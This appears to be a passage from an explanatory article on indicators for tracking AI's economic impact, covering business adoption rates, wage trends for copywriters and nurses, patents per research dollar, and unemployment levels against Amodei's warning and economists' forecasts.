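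Adoption outside technology and finance matters too. Nearly one in five American companies had used AI in the previous two weeks, according to Census Bureau figures reported by the Oman Observer in April 2026, and the rate was about twice as high in some industries. If use stays low in health care and other heavily regulated fields, rules and habits are probably holding it back. AI Frontiers also suggests watching wages and research. Falling pay for copywriters but not for nurses would support Acemoglu's view that AI can do only the easy tasks. More patents per dollar of research spending would be an early sign that AI was speeding up innovation, but there was no such rise by May 2026.

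Unemployment is the easiest figure to check but the hardest to interpret. A rate above 10% in 2030 would match Amodei's warning, and a rate of 6% would match what the median economist expected if AI progress is rapid. An ordinary recession could produce either rate, so economists would still need to find out whether the jobs lost were ones that AI could do.
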